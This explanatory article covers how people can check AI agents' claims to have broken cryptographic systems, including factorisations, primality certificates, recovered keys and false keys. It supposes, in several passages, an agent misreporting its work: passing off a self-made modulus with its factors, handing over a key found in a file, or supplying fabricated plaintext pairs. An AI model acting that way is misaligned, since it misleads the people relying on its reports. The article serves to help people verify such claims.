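# Whether an AI agent's cryptanalysis can be trusted when no human has checked the mathematics

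## What is being claimed when an AI agent says it has broken a cryptographic system?

Cryptography protects information with mathematical procedures that are quick to carry out with a secret key and, if the design is sound, impractically slow to undo without one. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat such a procedure without the key. A small community of specialists did nearly all of this work until AI agents joined them in 2026. An AI agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, and uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. These agents have recovered keys and devised attacks that human reviewers had missed.

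People who ask an AI agent to break a cryptographic system cannot always follow the result. Anthropic used one of its Claude models for two such projects in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the operator of one project was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and the researchers who validated the other were not experts in cryptography at all. This matters because agents are not reliable. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), acknowledges that models produce real results but says they are "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading".

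### Keys, ciphers and signatures

A symmetric cipher scrambles and unscrambles a message with the same key, which the sender and receiver share. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. AES repeats one scrambling step, called a round, at least ten times. Researchers often attack a version with fewer rounds, called a reduced-round cipher, to measure the full cipher's safety margin.

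Public-key cryptography gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt them. The keys are mathematically related, so an attacker could in principle compute the private key from the public one. The scheme is secure only as long as that computation takes too long to be practical. In elliptic-curve systems, for instance, the private key is a number d, and the public key is the point that results from adding a fixed point on a curve to itself d times. Computing the public key from d takes a fraction of a second, but recovering d from the public key on the common curve P-256 takes about 2^128 steps with the best non-quantum attack listed in lecture slides from UC San Diego.

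A digital signature uses the key pair in reverse. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers rely on signatures to confirm that a website is authentic.

In RSA, a public-key system, the key's owner picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, called the modulus. Factorisation means writing a whole number as a product of smaller ones. Anyone who factors the modulus can compute the private key almost at once.

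A key-recovery attack finds the secret key, or another key that does the same job. A lesser attack might only forge a single signature. Hash functions, which condense a message of any length into a short fingerprint, often have no key to recover, so the attacker looks for a collision, which is two different messages with the same fingerprint.

Cryptographers also use the word "broken" more broadly than the public does. If a cipher's designers claim that any attack will take at least 2^128 operations and someone describes one that takes 2^90, the cipher counts as broken in theory, although nobody could carry out either attack.

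### What the agent does

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 test tasks built on real cryptographic schemes, gives the clearest description of how an agent attempts a break. The agent gets a scheme's source code and works in a sealed-off computing environment. It reads the code for weaknesses and chooses a security game, a set of rules that fixes what an attacker may request and what counts as winning. It then writes a program that plays the game against a separate machine, which holds the secrets and responds only to permitted requests.

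Larger projects add a search of the published literature, long runs of experiments, and several copies of the model that criticise one another's ideas. Their costs vary widely. Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on each of its two main results. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost of using the model for its thirteen results at under $1,000, excluding the computing power needed to run the attacks.

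The operator usually receives some numbers, a program, a write-up and the agent's own account of its success. It isn't always obvious what the agent has broken. The five models that Fluri and colleagues tested defeated 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of those were defeated through a flaw in the design. Two more had gaps in their specifications, and in the other ten the agents exploited programming errors in the reference code.

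### Four kinds of claim

Whether anyone can trust the result without a human checking the mathematics depends on what exactly the agent claims, and there are four possibilities.

The agent may produce an object that others can check. Liu and colleagues published two different messages that have the same 160-bit fingerprint under a six-round version of Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard. This solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years, and anyone can confirm the match in milliseconds with a short program. The factors of an RSA modulus or a recovered key would also be objects of this kind.

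The agent may instead offer a method that people can run and that works on any instance, including keys not yet generated. Anthropic reports an attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, reduced to 13 of its 24 rounds. The program recovers the key from fewer than 2^30 encrypted texts (about a billion) in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, also runs, but only against a small version.

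Other methods would work, but they need more computation than anyone can perform. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for mathematical problems of the type that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The important claim is that if designers scaled these systems up in a certain way, their quantum security would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. The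 claim about the July attack on seven-round AES also concerns how much computation is needed, though the amount is far smaller, at 2^89 encryptions.

Finally, the agent may report that it found nothing. In the November release, Anthropic also said that it had found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system (lattices are the mathematical objects behind these standards). In its statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces, the company added that it had tested whether the quantum method could become a practical threat to widely deployed schemes and found that it could not.

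So a single announcement can mix different kinds of claims, and the public tends to hear only the most alarming. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that false claims of a break in RSA spread on social media in the two weeks before the release of the lattice papers, which were not about RSA.

### Finding and checking

Someone who wants to factor 1,022,117 and knows no shortcuts will try 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until reaching 1,009, the 169th prime and the first that divides it. Confirming the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. For an RSA modulus of 617 digits, a common length, a computer still does the multiplication in far less than a second, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers finish the search.

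The pair of factors is a certificate, a piece of data that lets anyone confirm an answer quickly without repeating the work that found it. The agent's reliability is irrelevant because anyone can multiply the two numbers and see whether the product is the modulus, regardless of whether the agent reasoned well, guessed, or wrote nonsense.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Does 1,022,117 have a factor between 2 and 1,010?" is such a question, and 1,009 is the certificate. Another is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins up to three variables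 with "or". The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. So although checking a factorisation is known to be easy, the difficulty of finding one is still a conjecture, if a well-tested one.

Conjectures about difficulty sometimes fail, and one did in 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Outside review was still pending when Enter.co covered the announcement in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, but by November Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, counted two AI disproofs and treated the hypothesis as false.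 In practice, finding a solution is still harder than checking one. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. The algorithm isn't polynomial either, so it leaves open whether P equals NP.

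This asymmetry applies fully to an object that the agent hands over, but only partly to a method. A claim that a method works on any instance covers every possible key, and a 128-bit cipher has 2^128 of them, so one recovered key certifies only one success. It doesn't even certify that the method produced the key, since an agent that had found the key in a file would hand over the same string. The remedy is to run the program again on a fresh challenge, a new secret that the agent has never had access to. Fluri and colleagues do this with every attack that their agents submit. In games where a blind guess wins half the time, they require at least 17 wins out of 20, which a guesser would manage about once in a thousand attempts. Repeated tests give statistical evidence about keys drawn the way the testers drew them. That evidence can be very strong, but it is not a certificate, and an attack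 that fails on one key in fifty might well pass.

When an agent claims only that an attack would succeed with a given number of steps and amount of data and memory, there is no recovered key to check, because nobody will ever run the attack to completion. The only evidence is an argument that those resources would suffice. A formal proof, written so that a small program can check every step, can certify a theorem within that argument. Someone must still check that the theorem matches the announced claim. Martin reports that only AI models had done this for the lattice papers by the time of publication.

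Negative results are the hardest to check, because the definition of NP guarantees a certificate for every "yes" answer but not for a "no". An efficient attack on a cipher can be demonstrated by presenting it, but proving that none exists would require ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. For the public-key systems in use, a general proof of that kind would also prove that P and NP differ, and no one is close to proving that. Some narrower negative results do have certificates. For example, Liu and colleagues publish machine-checked proofs that particular sets of conditions have no solution, though each proof rules out only one route of attack.

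### Answers, methods and reasons

Checking an answer, checking a method and understanding why the method works are separate tasks, and people who have done one easily assume they have also done the next.

In October 2026 an internal Claude model traced the origin of several "seeds", numbers that help define the elliptic curves in a US signature standard. The National Security Agency had supplied them without saying where they came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes the seeds as "just timestamps", meaning that someone had started an ordinary random-number generator from the computer's clock. For P-256, news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the seed is the 1,842nd candidate from a run dated 16 August 1997. Anyone can start the generator from the published timestamp and compare all 160 bits. A chance match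 is not a serious worry, because the seconds in a decade times a few thousand candidates give about 10^12 combinations, against some 10^48 possible seeds. The checked result explains where the seed came from but does not break the signature standard.

The LEA attack passed its tests before anyone fully understood it. Anthropic's researchers are confident in the attack because they can choose a random key and watch the program recover it. At the time of writing, they could not yet say exactly how many encrypted texts the attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover than others.

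Liu and colleagues hold that a collision that passes an independent check also certifies the model's algebra and probability estimates. That seems too strong. The collision proves that the search found a collision, but a search can succeed even if the theory behind it gives the wrong odds, or because of some feature of the cipher that the theory omits. A series of runs that each took about as long as the theory predicted would be better evidence, though it still wouldn't explain why the attack works. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether these two messages collide. But Liu and colleagues plan to extend their mechanisms to versions with more rounds, where no computer can finish the search and any claim would depend on the theory being right.

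## How can someone who knows no number theory check a factorisation?

School arithmetic settles whether a factorisation is right, provided that the person checking it starts from the right number.

The number to be factored, called the modulus, has to come from wherever its owner published it, not from the agent's report. An agent that had failed to break a bank's key could pick two primes, multiply them and report the product as the bank's modulus, along with its factors, and every later part of the check would succeed. A website's modulus is in the file the site sends to each browser to prove its identity (also called a "certificate", in an unrelated sense). The free program OpenSSL can print the modulus from a saved copy of that file in base 16, and Python can convert it to ordinary decimal digits.

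A number's name can also mislead. In 1991 the company RSA Security began publishing numbers for people to factor, with names such as RSA-260. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that the figure in the name may count either decimal digits or binary digits (bits), so RSA-768, which has 768 bits, is smaller than RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits. RSA-270 and RSA-896 are different numbers that both have 270 decimal digits.

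Next, each factor must be a whole number greater than 1 and smaller than the modulus. Without that condition, 1 × N would count as a factorisation of any N.

The checker can then multiply the factors in two unrelated programs. An ordinary calculator or spreadsheet won't do, because it keeps only about 15 digits of a result. Anyone can divide a 260-digit number by a random 130-digit one, round the answer, and get a pair whose product agrees with the target in roughly its first 130 digits, so these tools wouldn't expose a false pair. Python and bc, a calculator program that comes with many Linux systems, both keep every digit and have separate arithmetic code. Many mathematical packages, including SageMath and Mathematica, rely on the same library, GMP, so agreement between those two would be weaker evidence. A checking program that the agent wrote doesn't count as one of the two programs.

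The last step is to compare every digit by computer. If p and q are the claimed factors, `p*q - N` should be exactly 0 in both programs.

### A check by hand

An old method can test whether p × q = N without a computer. The checker picks a small number m and finds the remainders of p, q and N after division by m. If p × q = N, the product of the remainders of p and q must leave the same remainder as N when divided by m.

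For m = 9 the remainder is easy to find, because a number and the sum of its digits have the same remainder. In the previous section's example, 1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013, the digits of the factors add up to 10 and 5. Their remainders are 1 and 5, and 1 × 5 = 5. The digits of 1,022,117 add up to 14, which also has remainder 5.

A random wrong product passes a test modulo m about once in m times, since it is about equally likely to leave any of the m remainders. But real errors aren't random. Copying 1,013 as 1,031 doesn't change the digit sum, so a test modulo 9 will never reveal the mistake. A test modulo 11 does, because the correct factors and 1,022,117 both give 8, while the miscopied pair gives 9.

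A dishonest supplier can construct a wrong pair of factors that passes both tests. To guard against this, the checker can choose m at random from the 20-digit primes after receiving the factors. Suppose the factors have 130 digits each and the target has 260. If the product is wrong, it differs from the target by a number of at most 260 digits, which can have at most 13 prime factors of 20 digits. The test misses the error only if m is one of these. There are about 2 × 10^18 primes of 20 digits, so the chance of missing the error is less than 1 in 10^17, whichever wrong pair the supplier chose.

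### From the factors to the private key

In a common textbook example of RSA, the public key consists of the modulus 3233 and the exponent e = 17. An attacker finds that 3233 = 61 × 53, subtracts 1 from each factor and multiplies the results to get 60 × 52 = 3120. The private key is the number d for which 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120.

Repeated division finds it:

- 3120 = 183 × 17 + 9
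- 17 = 1 × 9 + 8
- 9 = 1 × 8 + 1

Working back from the last line gives 1 = 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17. So −367 meets the requirement for d, and adding 3120 gives the positive value d = 2753. This value is correct because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1.

To encrypt the message 65, the sender raises it to the 17th power and keeps only the remainder on division by 3233. Squaring repeatedly and taking the remainder each time keeps the numbers small. The 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers of 65 leave remainders of 992, 1232, 1547 and 789. Multiplying 789 by 65 and taking the remainder gives 2790, the encrypted message.

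Decryption raises 2790 to the power 2753 in the same way. Since 2753 = 2048 + 512 + 128 + 64 + 1, the owner needs the powers of 2790 with those exponents, which leave 545, 134, 1765, 632 and 2790. Their product leaves 65, the original message. This works because any message that shares no factor with 3233 leaves remainder 1 when someone raises it to the power 3120. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 15 × 3120 + 1, which amounts to multiplying it by 1 fifteen times. (Messages that do share a factor also come back correctly, by a slightly longer argument.)

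### RSA-260

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 was the largest challenge number to be publicly factored. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke* reported that he gave almost no details of his method, except to say, perhaps as a joke, that he had used pencil and paper. The magazine wrote that he seemed not to have used AI, and presumed that he had sampled primes at random and tried each one. He can't have found the factor that way, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of 130 digits.

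Lu published a technical account on 9 September. According to the summary in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he used the general number field sieve, the fastest publicly known method for numbers of this kind on ordinary computers. The small example above shows the idea behind the sieve. The square of 57 is 3249, which is 3233 + 4^2, so 57^2 and 4^2 leave the same remainder when divided by 3233. Subtracting 4 from 57 gives one factor, 53, and adding 4 to 57 gives the other, 61.

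Nobody can guess such a pair of squares for a 260-digit number, so the sieve collects "relations", which are equations modulo N between products of small factors, and looks for a selection of them that multiplies to a square on both sides. Lu's run produced about 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. Finding a suitable selection meant solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows.

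Lu adapted CADO-NFS, a free program, to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The whole computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for collecting relations, and Lu put the equivalent cost at around $414,000. The main computation lasted roughly two weeks. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the previous record, RSA-250, took 2,700 core-years on conventional processors. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to be about three times as expensive.

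Cognition's Devin AI coding agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Lu says this was an engineering improvement to a known algorithm, and it reduced the resources needed in practice to collect relations about tenfold compared with the best public work.

For the six days before Lu's account appeared, people could confirm the factorisation without knowing anything reliable about how he had done it. Scientific American pointed out that one division was enough, although an ordinary calculator can't handle that many digits. The two factors are available from separate places. *43973...80581 divides RSA-260*, a forum thread about the announcement, prints the smaller one in full. The day after Lu's post, Gudipati (2026) gave the larger one in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, a PrimePages database entry that lists it as prime. A reader can check these against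 a copy of RSA-260 that is older than the announcement.

A reader can also test the factors by hand. Multiplying their last five digits gives 80,581 × 78,379 = 6,315,858,199, which ends in 58199, as RSA-260 does. The digits of the factors add up to 587 and 614. Both sums leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 9, so the product must leave 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of RSA-260 add up to 1,102, which does leave 4. When divided by 11, the factors leave 1 and 6, so the product must leave 6, and RSA-260 does. Only one random wrong pair in a few million would pass all of these tests, and the full multiplication leaves no doubt.

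Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, then broke the record by factoring RSA-896. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such results, dates the factorisation to 19 September and marks the product of the factors as verified. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Claude helped him move CADO-NFS to GPUs, that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and that the algorithm itself did not improve significantly. In November Lu factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter. By the website's extrapolation, a 2048-bit modulus would need about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or some 10^12 GPU-years.

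The rumour of late November that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048 could not be checked by multiplication, because nobody offered any factors. Elon Musk wrote that he had "heard this from a few people". According to Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), the agency's cryptographers were reviewing the claim intensively, although no laboratory had made it in public. RSA-2048 is also the name of a particular 617-digit challenge number. A laboratory that could factor this number could prove it by posting a single factor, without revealing anything about its method.

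A correct product also doesn't show that the number was hard to factor. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, 2026) describes free software that factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in under two minutes on a consumer graphics card. The software needed about 700 GPU-hours on data-centre hardware to factor the 512-bit RSA-155. If a number's two primes are very close together, as 53 and 61 are, the difference-of-squares trick finds them almost immediately, however long the number is. Whoever chooses the number can therefore make it easy to factor, as the organisers of staged quantum factorisations have done.

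### Are the factors prime?

Multiplying the factors together doesn't show that they are prime, but often that doesn't matter. If the owner of a modulus made it by multiplying two primes, any divisor other than 1 and the modulus itself must be one of those primes, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. The factors of RSA-260 are therefore prime if RSA Security made the number this way, as it said it did.

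Whether the factors are prime does matter when nobody knows how the number was generated. Suppose an agent splits 1105 into 5 × 221 and calls both factors prime, although 221 = 13 × 17. Calculating the private key from 4 × 220 = 880 with e = 7 then gives d = 503. The message 2 encrypts to 128, but this key decrypts 128 to 682, so a trial decryption exposes the mistake. It would not expose the mistake if the composite factor were a Carmichael number, a rare kind of composite of which the smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Carmichael numbers behave like primes in the theorem behind RSA, so the key works even though the claim of primality is false.

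Primality also matters when the agent supplies a prime for other people to use. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, for example, two parties agree on a secret by doing arithmetic modulo a public prime. A supplier who substitutes a suitably chosen composite number may be able to recover the secret.

Nobody can check that a 130-digit number is prime by trying all possible divisors, so the usual method is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks for behaviour that is impossible for a prime. It relies on two facts about a prime n. If a is a whole number between 1 and n, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n. The only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1.

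The test runs as follows for an odd number n:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. Call that odd number t, and the number of halvings s.
2. Pick a base a between 2 and n − 2 and compute the remainder of a^t.
3. If it is 1 or n − 1, then n passes for this base.
4. Otherwise square the remainder up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 turns up, n passes. If it never does, n is certainly composite.

A prime passes the Miller-Rabin test for every base, while a composite passes for at most a quarter of them. A composite therefore passes with k independently chosen random bases with probability at most 4^-k, which is less than one in 10^24 for 40 bases. This bound holds even for a composite that an opponent designed, provided the opponent cannot predict the bases.

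If the test always uses base 2, it passes 2047, which is composite (23 × 89). For n = 2047, n − 1 = 2046 = 2 × 1023, so t = 1023. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2047, and 1023 is a multiple of 11, 2^1023 also leaves remainder 1, and 2047 passes. With base 3, the remainder is 1565, so the test correctly identifies 2047 as composite.

Adding more fixed bases doesn't solve the problem. In 1995 the mathematician François Arnault published a 397-digit composite that passes the test for every prime base below 307. When the bases are fixed, someone designing such a number knows which conditions it must meet and can choose prime factors that meet them all.

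In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) looked for this weakness in a broad range of widely used cryptographic libraries by trying to construct composites that the libraries' primality tests would accept. They could construct composites that always passed in four libraries, Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt, JavaScript Big Number and WolfSSL. They also built 1024-bit composites that always passed in GMP at its recommended minimum number of rounds. GMP chose its bases with a random-number generator but started it from the same state each time, so an attacker could work out the bases in advance.

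OpenSSL used unpredictable bases but too few of them, running only two rounds by default for a 2048-bit number. That is reasonable for numbers the program has drawn at random, because very few random composites of that size pass even one round, but not for a number supplied by a stranger. The researchers constructed composites that passed with probability 1/16, although the advertised error rate was 2^-80.

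Both libraries have since changed. OpenSSL 3.0 runs at least 64 rounds, and at least 128 for numbers above 2048 bits. Since version 6.2, GMP has included the Baillie–PSW test, which Albrecht and colleagues recommended. It combines Miller–Rabin for base 2 with a test that uses Lucas sequences (relatives of the Fibonacci numbers). Nobody has published a composite that passes both, though mathematicians suspect such numbers exist. Someone who doesn't know which version of a library they have can ask for 64 rounds with fresh random bases.

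### Certificates of primality

With a primality certificate, the checker doesn't need to know how the supplier or the software chose the bases. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. For a prime n, it consists of a base a and the prime factors of n − 1. The checker confirms that a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and that for each prime factor r of n − 1, a^((n−1)/r) leaves a remainder other than 1.

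For 61, the larger factor in the RSA example, the certificate is the base 2 together with 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. 2^60 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 61, while 2^30, 2^20 and 2^12 leave 60, 47 and 9. The powers of 2 therefore go through 60 different remainders before they repeat. This is possible only if no number from 1 to 60 shares a factor with 61, which means that 61 is prime. The primes 2, 3 and 5 need their own certificates if they aren't obvious, and for a large n this process continues with smaller primes until anyone can recognise them as prime.

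The drawback is that the supplier has to factor n − 1, which may be as hard as breaking an RSA key when the prime n has several hundred digits.

Elliptic-curve certificates avoid this problem by replacing n − 1 with the number of points on an elliptic curve modulo n, which varies from curve to curve. The supplier tries curves until this number is a product of small factors and one large probable prime r. The certificate records the curve and a point on it that gives the curve's zero point for the first time when r copies of it are added together. If n were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the curve modulo that factor would have too few points for this to happen when r is large enough. So n is prime if r is prime. The supplier then repeats the process for r, which is smaller than n, and continues until the numbers are small.

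The supplier does all the searching and records the steps in a certificate, which the checker only has to follow. The free program PARI/GP has one command to produce such a certificate and another to check it. For a factor of RSA-260, both should finish within seconds on a laptop.

### What is still a matter of trust

The person who does all this still relies on the arithmetic software and the computer running it. Processors occasionally get arithmetic wrong. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip gave incorrect answers to some divisions, after his calculations with primes failed to agree. Two programs on one faulty chip could make the same error, so it is better to run the second on another computer, preferably one that the agent has never been able to alter.

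The source of the number is harder to verify, because arithmetic can't show whose modulus it is. To confirm a challenge number, the reader only needs an old copy of the published list. With a bank's key, the reader relies on having connected to the real bank when fetching it, and if the agent fetched it for them, they are still trusting the agent.

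## How can someone check that a recovered key is the right one?

A secret key is usually a long string of random-looking digits, and a wrong key looks the same, so the way to check a key is to use it. The right test depends on whether the key belongs to a public-key system or a symmetric cipher, and on what data the checker already has for comparison.

### Testing a private key

In most public-key systems, anyone who has a private key can compute the matching public key. The checker can do this with the key the agent claims to have recovered and compare the result with the public key the owner published.

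In a toy version of Diffie–Hellman, for example, everyone uses the prime 23 and the base 5. A user whose private key is 6 publishes the remainder of 5^6 on division by 23, which is 8. If an agent reports that the private key for 8 is 6, the checker repeats the calculation and gets 8. If the agent had reported 7, the checker would have got 17. The same check works for elliptic-curve keys. On P-256, each public key has exactly one private key in the range that the standard allows, so a match proves that the recovered key is the right one. An RSA private-key file normally contains the two primes, so the checker can multiply them and compare the product with the modulus in the public key.

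Comparing public keys can give a false match, because many private-key files also hold a copy of the public key, and some commands print that copy instead of computing the public key from the private one. An agent could put a bank's public key in a file next to a meaningless private key, and the printed key would match the bank's. OpenSSL's `pkey` command has a `-check` option that tests whether the private and public keys in a file belong together.

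Signing a message avoids this trap:

1. Get the public key from the owner's own website or records, not from the agent.
2. Make up a message, such as today's date followed by a few random words.
3. Sign it with the claimed private key.
4. Verify the signature with standard software, using the public key from step 1.

The message has to be new because old signatures are easy to copy. In 2016 Craig Wright, who said he was Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, published a signature as evidence, and readers soon found that it came from a 2009 Bitcoin transaction.

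The checker also has to choose the message. In textbook RSA, the owner signs by raising the message to the power d, and anyone can verify by raising the signature to the power e. With the earlier public key, 3233 and e = 17, someone who has no private key can pick 2 as the signature and compute 2^17, which leaves remainder 1752. So 2 is a valid signature on the message 1752. The trick gives no control over the message, and it fails as soon as someone else picks one. (Real systems sign a fingerprint of the message, which also blocks it.)

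If the agent does the signing, the test shows only that the agent can produce signatures. It might have found a way to forge them or have access to the owner's computer. To test the key itself, the checker should sign with it on a machine that the agent can't reach. The same procedure works for newer schemes, including HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK for which Anthropic's attack recovered a key. For a key that only decrypts, the checker can encrypt a random number with the public key and see whether the claimed private key recovers it.

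In May 2026, the owner of a lost Bitcoin wallet in effect carried out a signing test. A Bitcoin payment is a message signed with the wallet's private key, and computers across the network verify the signature before they accept the payment. *This Bitcoiner Claims Claude AI Helped Recover 5 BTC Dormant Since 2015* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that a pseudonymous X user uploaded the contents of an old college computer to Claude. About 5 bitcoins, worth some $400,000, then left a wallet that had been inactive for more than 11 years. According to TechSpot, Claude had found a wallet file from December 2019 that reportedly contained the private keys. Recovery experts described this as file forensics rather than breaking cryptography.

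The payment proves that whoever sent it had a working key. It doesn't show how the sender got the key, and Gizmodo treats Claude's part in the recovery as the user's claim.

### Different keys that do the same job

A recovered key can differ from the owner's and still decrypt every message the owner's key can, so checking whether the two match can reject a working key. In the RSA example, the owner's private key was 2753, but 413 works equally well. The calculation of 2753 used 3120, the product of 60 and 52, but any common multiple of those two numbers would work. The smallest is 780, and 413 is a valid key because 17 × 413 = 9 × 780 + 1.

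Bitcoin has far more duplicates. A common type of address is a 160-bit fingerprint of a public key, and there are nearly 2^256 private keys, so about 2^96 private keys lead to each address. Any of them could spend the money there, though nobody has ever found two for the same address.

A recovered key can be correct and still not load into the owner's software. In the signature system Ed25519, the private-key file stores a random string, which the software hashes to get the number it signs with. An attacker who solved the mathematical problem behind the system would obtain the number but not the string. A short program could still sign any message with that number, and every standard verifier would accept the signature. It is therefore fine for the agent to write its own signing program, as long as the checker verifies the signatures with standard software.

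These all count as breaks because the owner relied on nobody else being able to sign or decrypt. For example, a bank would accept a forged transfer signed with any of several equivalent keys.

### Testing the key of a symmetric cipher

A symmetric cipher has no public key to compare with, so the checker needs some known plaintext, which is a piece of a message in both its original and its encrypted form. The checker encrypts the original with the claimed key and sees whether the result matches the encrypted form. The known plaintext might come from the owner's records or from a predictable part of a file, such as the standard opening of a PDF. It must not come from the agent, which could encrypt any text with any key and present the two as a matching pair.

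A wrong key can also match all the data used to test it by chance. Such a key is called a false key, and a short calculation gives the expected number of them.

Suppose the cipher has a k-bit key and encrypts b-bit blocks. A wrong key turns the known block into an effectively random one. There are 2^b possible blocks, so the chance of producing the right one is 2^(-b), and the chance of matching n blocks is 2^(-nb). There are about 2^k wrong keys, so the expected number of false keys, meaning wrong keys that match all n blocks, is about 2^(k − nb).

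The table gives the results for three ciphers. DES is the older US standard that AES replaced.

| Cipher | Key bits (k) | Block bits (b) | False keys, 1 block | 2 blocks | 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 56 | 64 | 2^-8 | 2^-72 | 2^-136 |
| AES-128 | 128 | 128 | about 1 | 2^-128 | 2^-256 |
| AES-256 | 256 | 128 | 2^128 | about 1 | 2^-128 |

With DES, one block is nearly enough, because a false key matches the block in only about one case in 256. With AES-128, one block leaves about one false key on average. There is none 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more otherwise. Someone who could search all the keys in random order and stopped at the first match would find the true key about 63% of the time. A second block removes practically all doubt. AES-256 needs three blocks for the same assurance, because its key is twice as long as its block.

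The formula counts every key that an exhaustive search could find. It is simpler to hold back one block from the agent and then test only the recovered key on it. A wrong AES key passes this test with probability 2^-128, no matter how many keys the agent tried.

Both calculations assume that a wrong key gives output unrelated to the right key's. A cipher with only a few rounds may not mix the key in thoroughly, so a key with a few wrong bits can match more often than the formula predicts. Testing extra blocks takes very little computation, so a checker with a reduced-round cipher might as well test a hundred.

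Password searches often turn up false keys. WinZip's AES format stores a 16-bit value so that software can reject most wrong passwords quickly. About one wrong password in 65,536 passes this check, so a search through a trillion guesses would leave about 15 million wrong ones. The format also contains an 80-bit authentication code, which rules out practically all of those. An agent that reports a password after only the quick check has given little evidence that it is correct, so the owner should insist on opening the file.

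### When only the encrypted text survives

Sometimes there is no known plaintext, and the only evidence for a key is that the decrypted message makes sense. This happens mostly with old ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that AI is helping non-specialists read historical sources in cipher, which used to be work for scholars and dedicated hobbyists.

A readable message is good evidence that the key is right only if the message is long enough. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacements throughout the message. The encrypted word XQKVB could then be HOUSE, MONEY or any other five-letter word without a repeated letter, depending on the key, and nothing in the encrypted word shows which is correct.

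The same reasoning gives both the number of false keys and the message length needed to rule them out. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log2(26) bits of information, about 4.7. English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter because so much of it is predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits is called the redundancy. It means that a fraction of about 2^(−3.2n) of all n-letter strings read as English. If there are 2^H equally likely keys, where H is the entropy of the key, then about 2^(H − 3.2n) wrong keys will give a readable message.

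The expected number of false solutions falls to 1 when n = H/3.2. Shannon named this length the unicity distance in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the paper that founded the mathematical study of ciphers. A substitution cipher has 26! keys (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1), which is about 4 × 10^26 or 2^88.4, so its unicity distance is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Each further letter divides the expected number of false solutions by about nine, and at 40 letters that number is roughly one in a trillion.

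Shannon reached 27 letters by a slightly different method and checked the figure against experiments. With 30 letters there was nearly always only one solution, and with 20 it was usually easy to find several. He concluded from this that a solution is trustworthy if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if the text is about that length or shorter.

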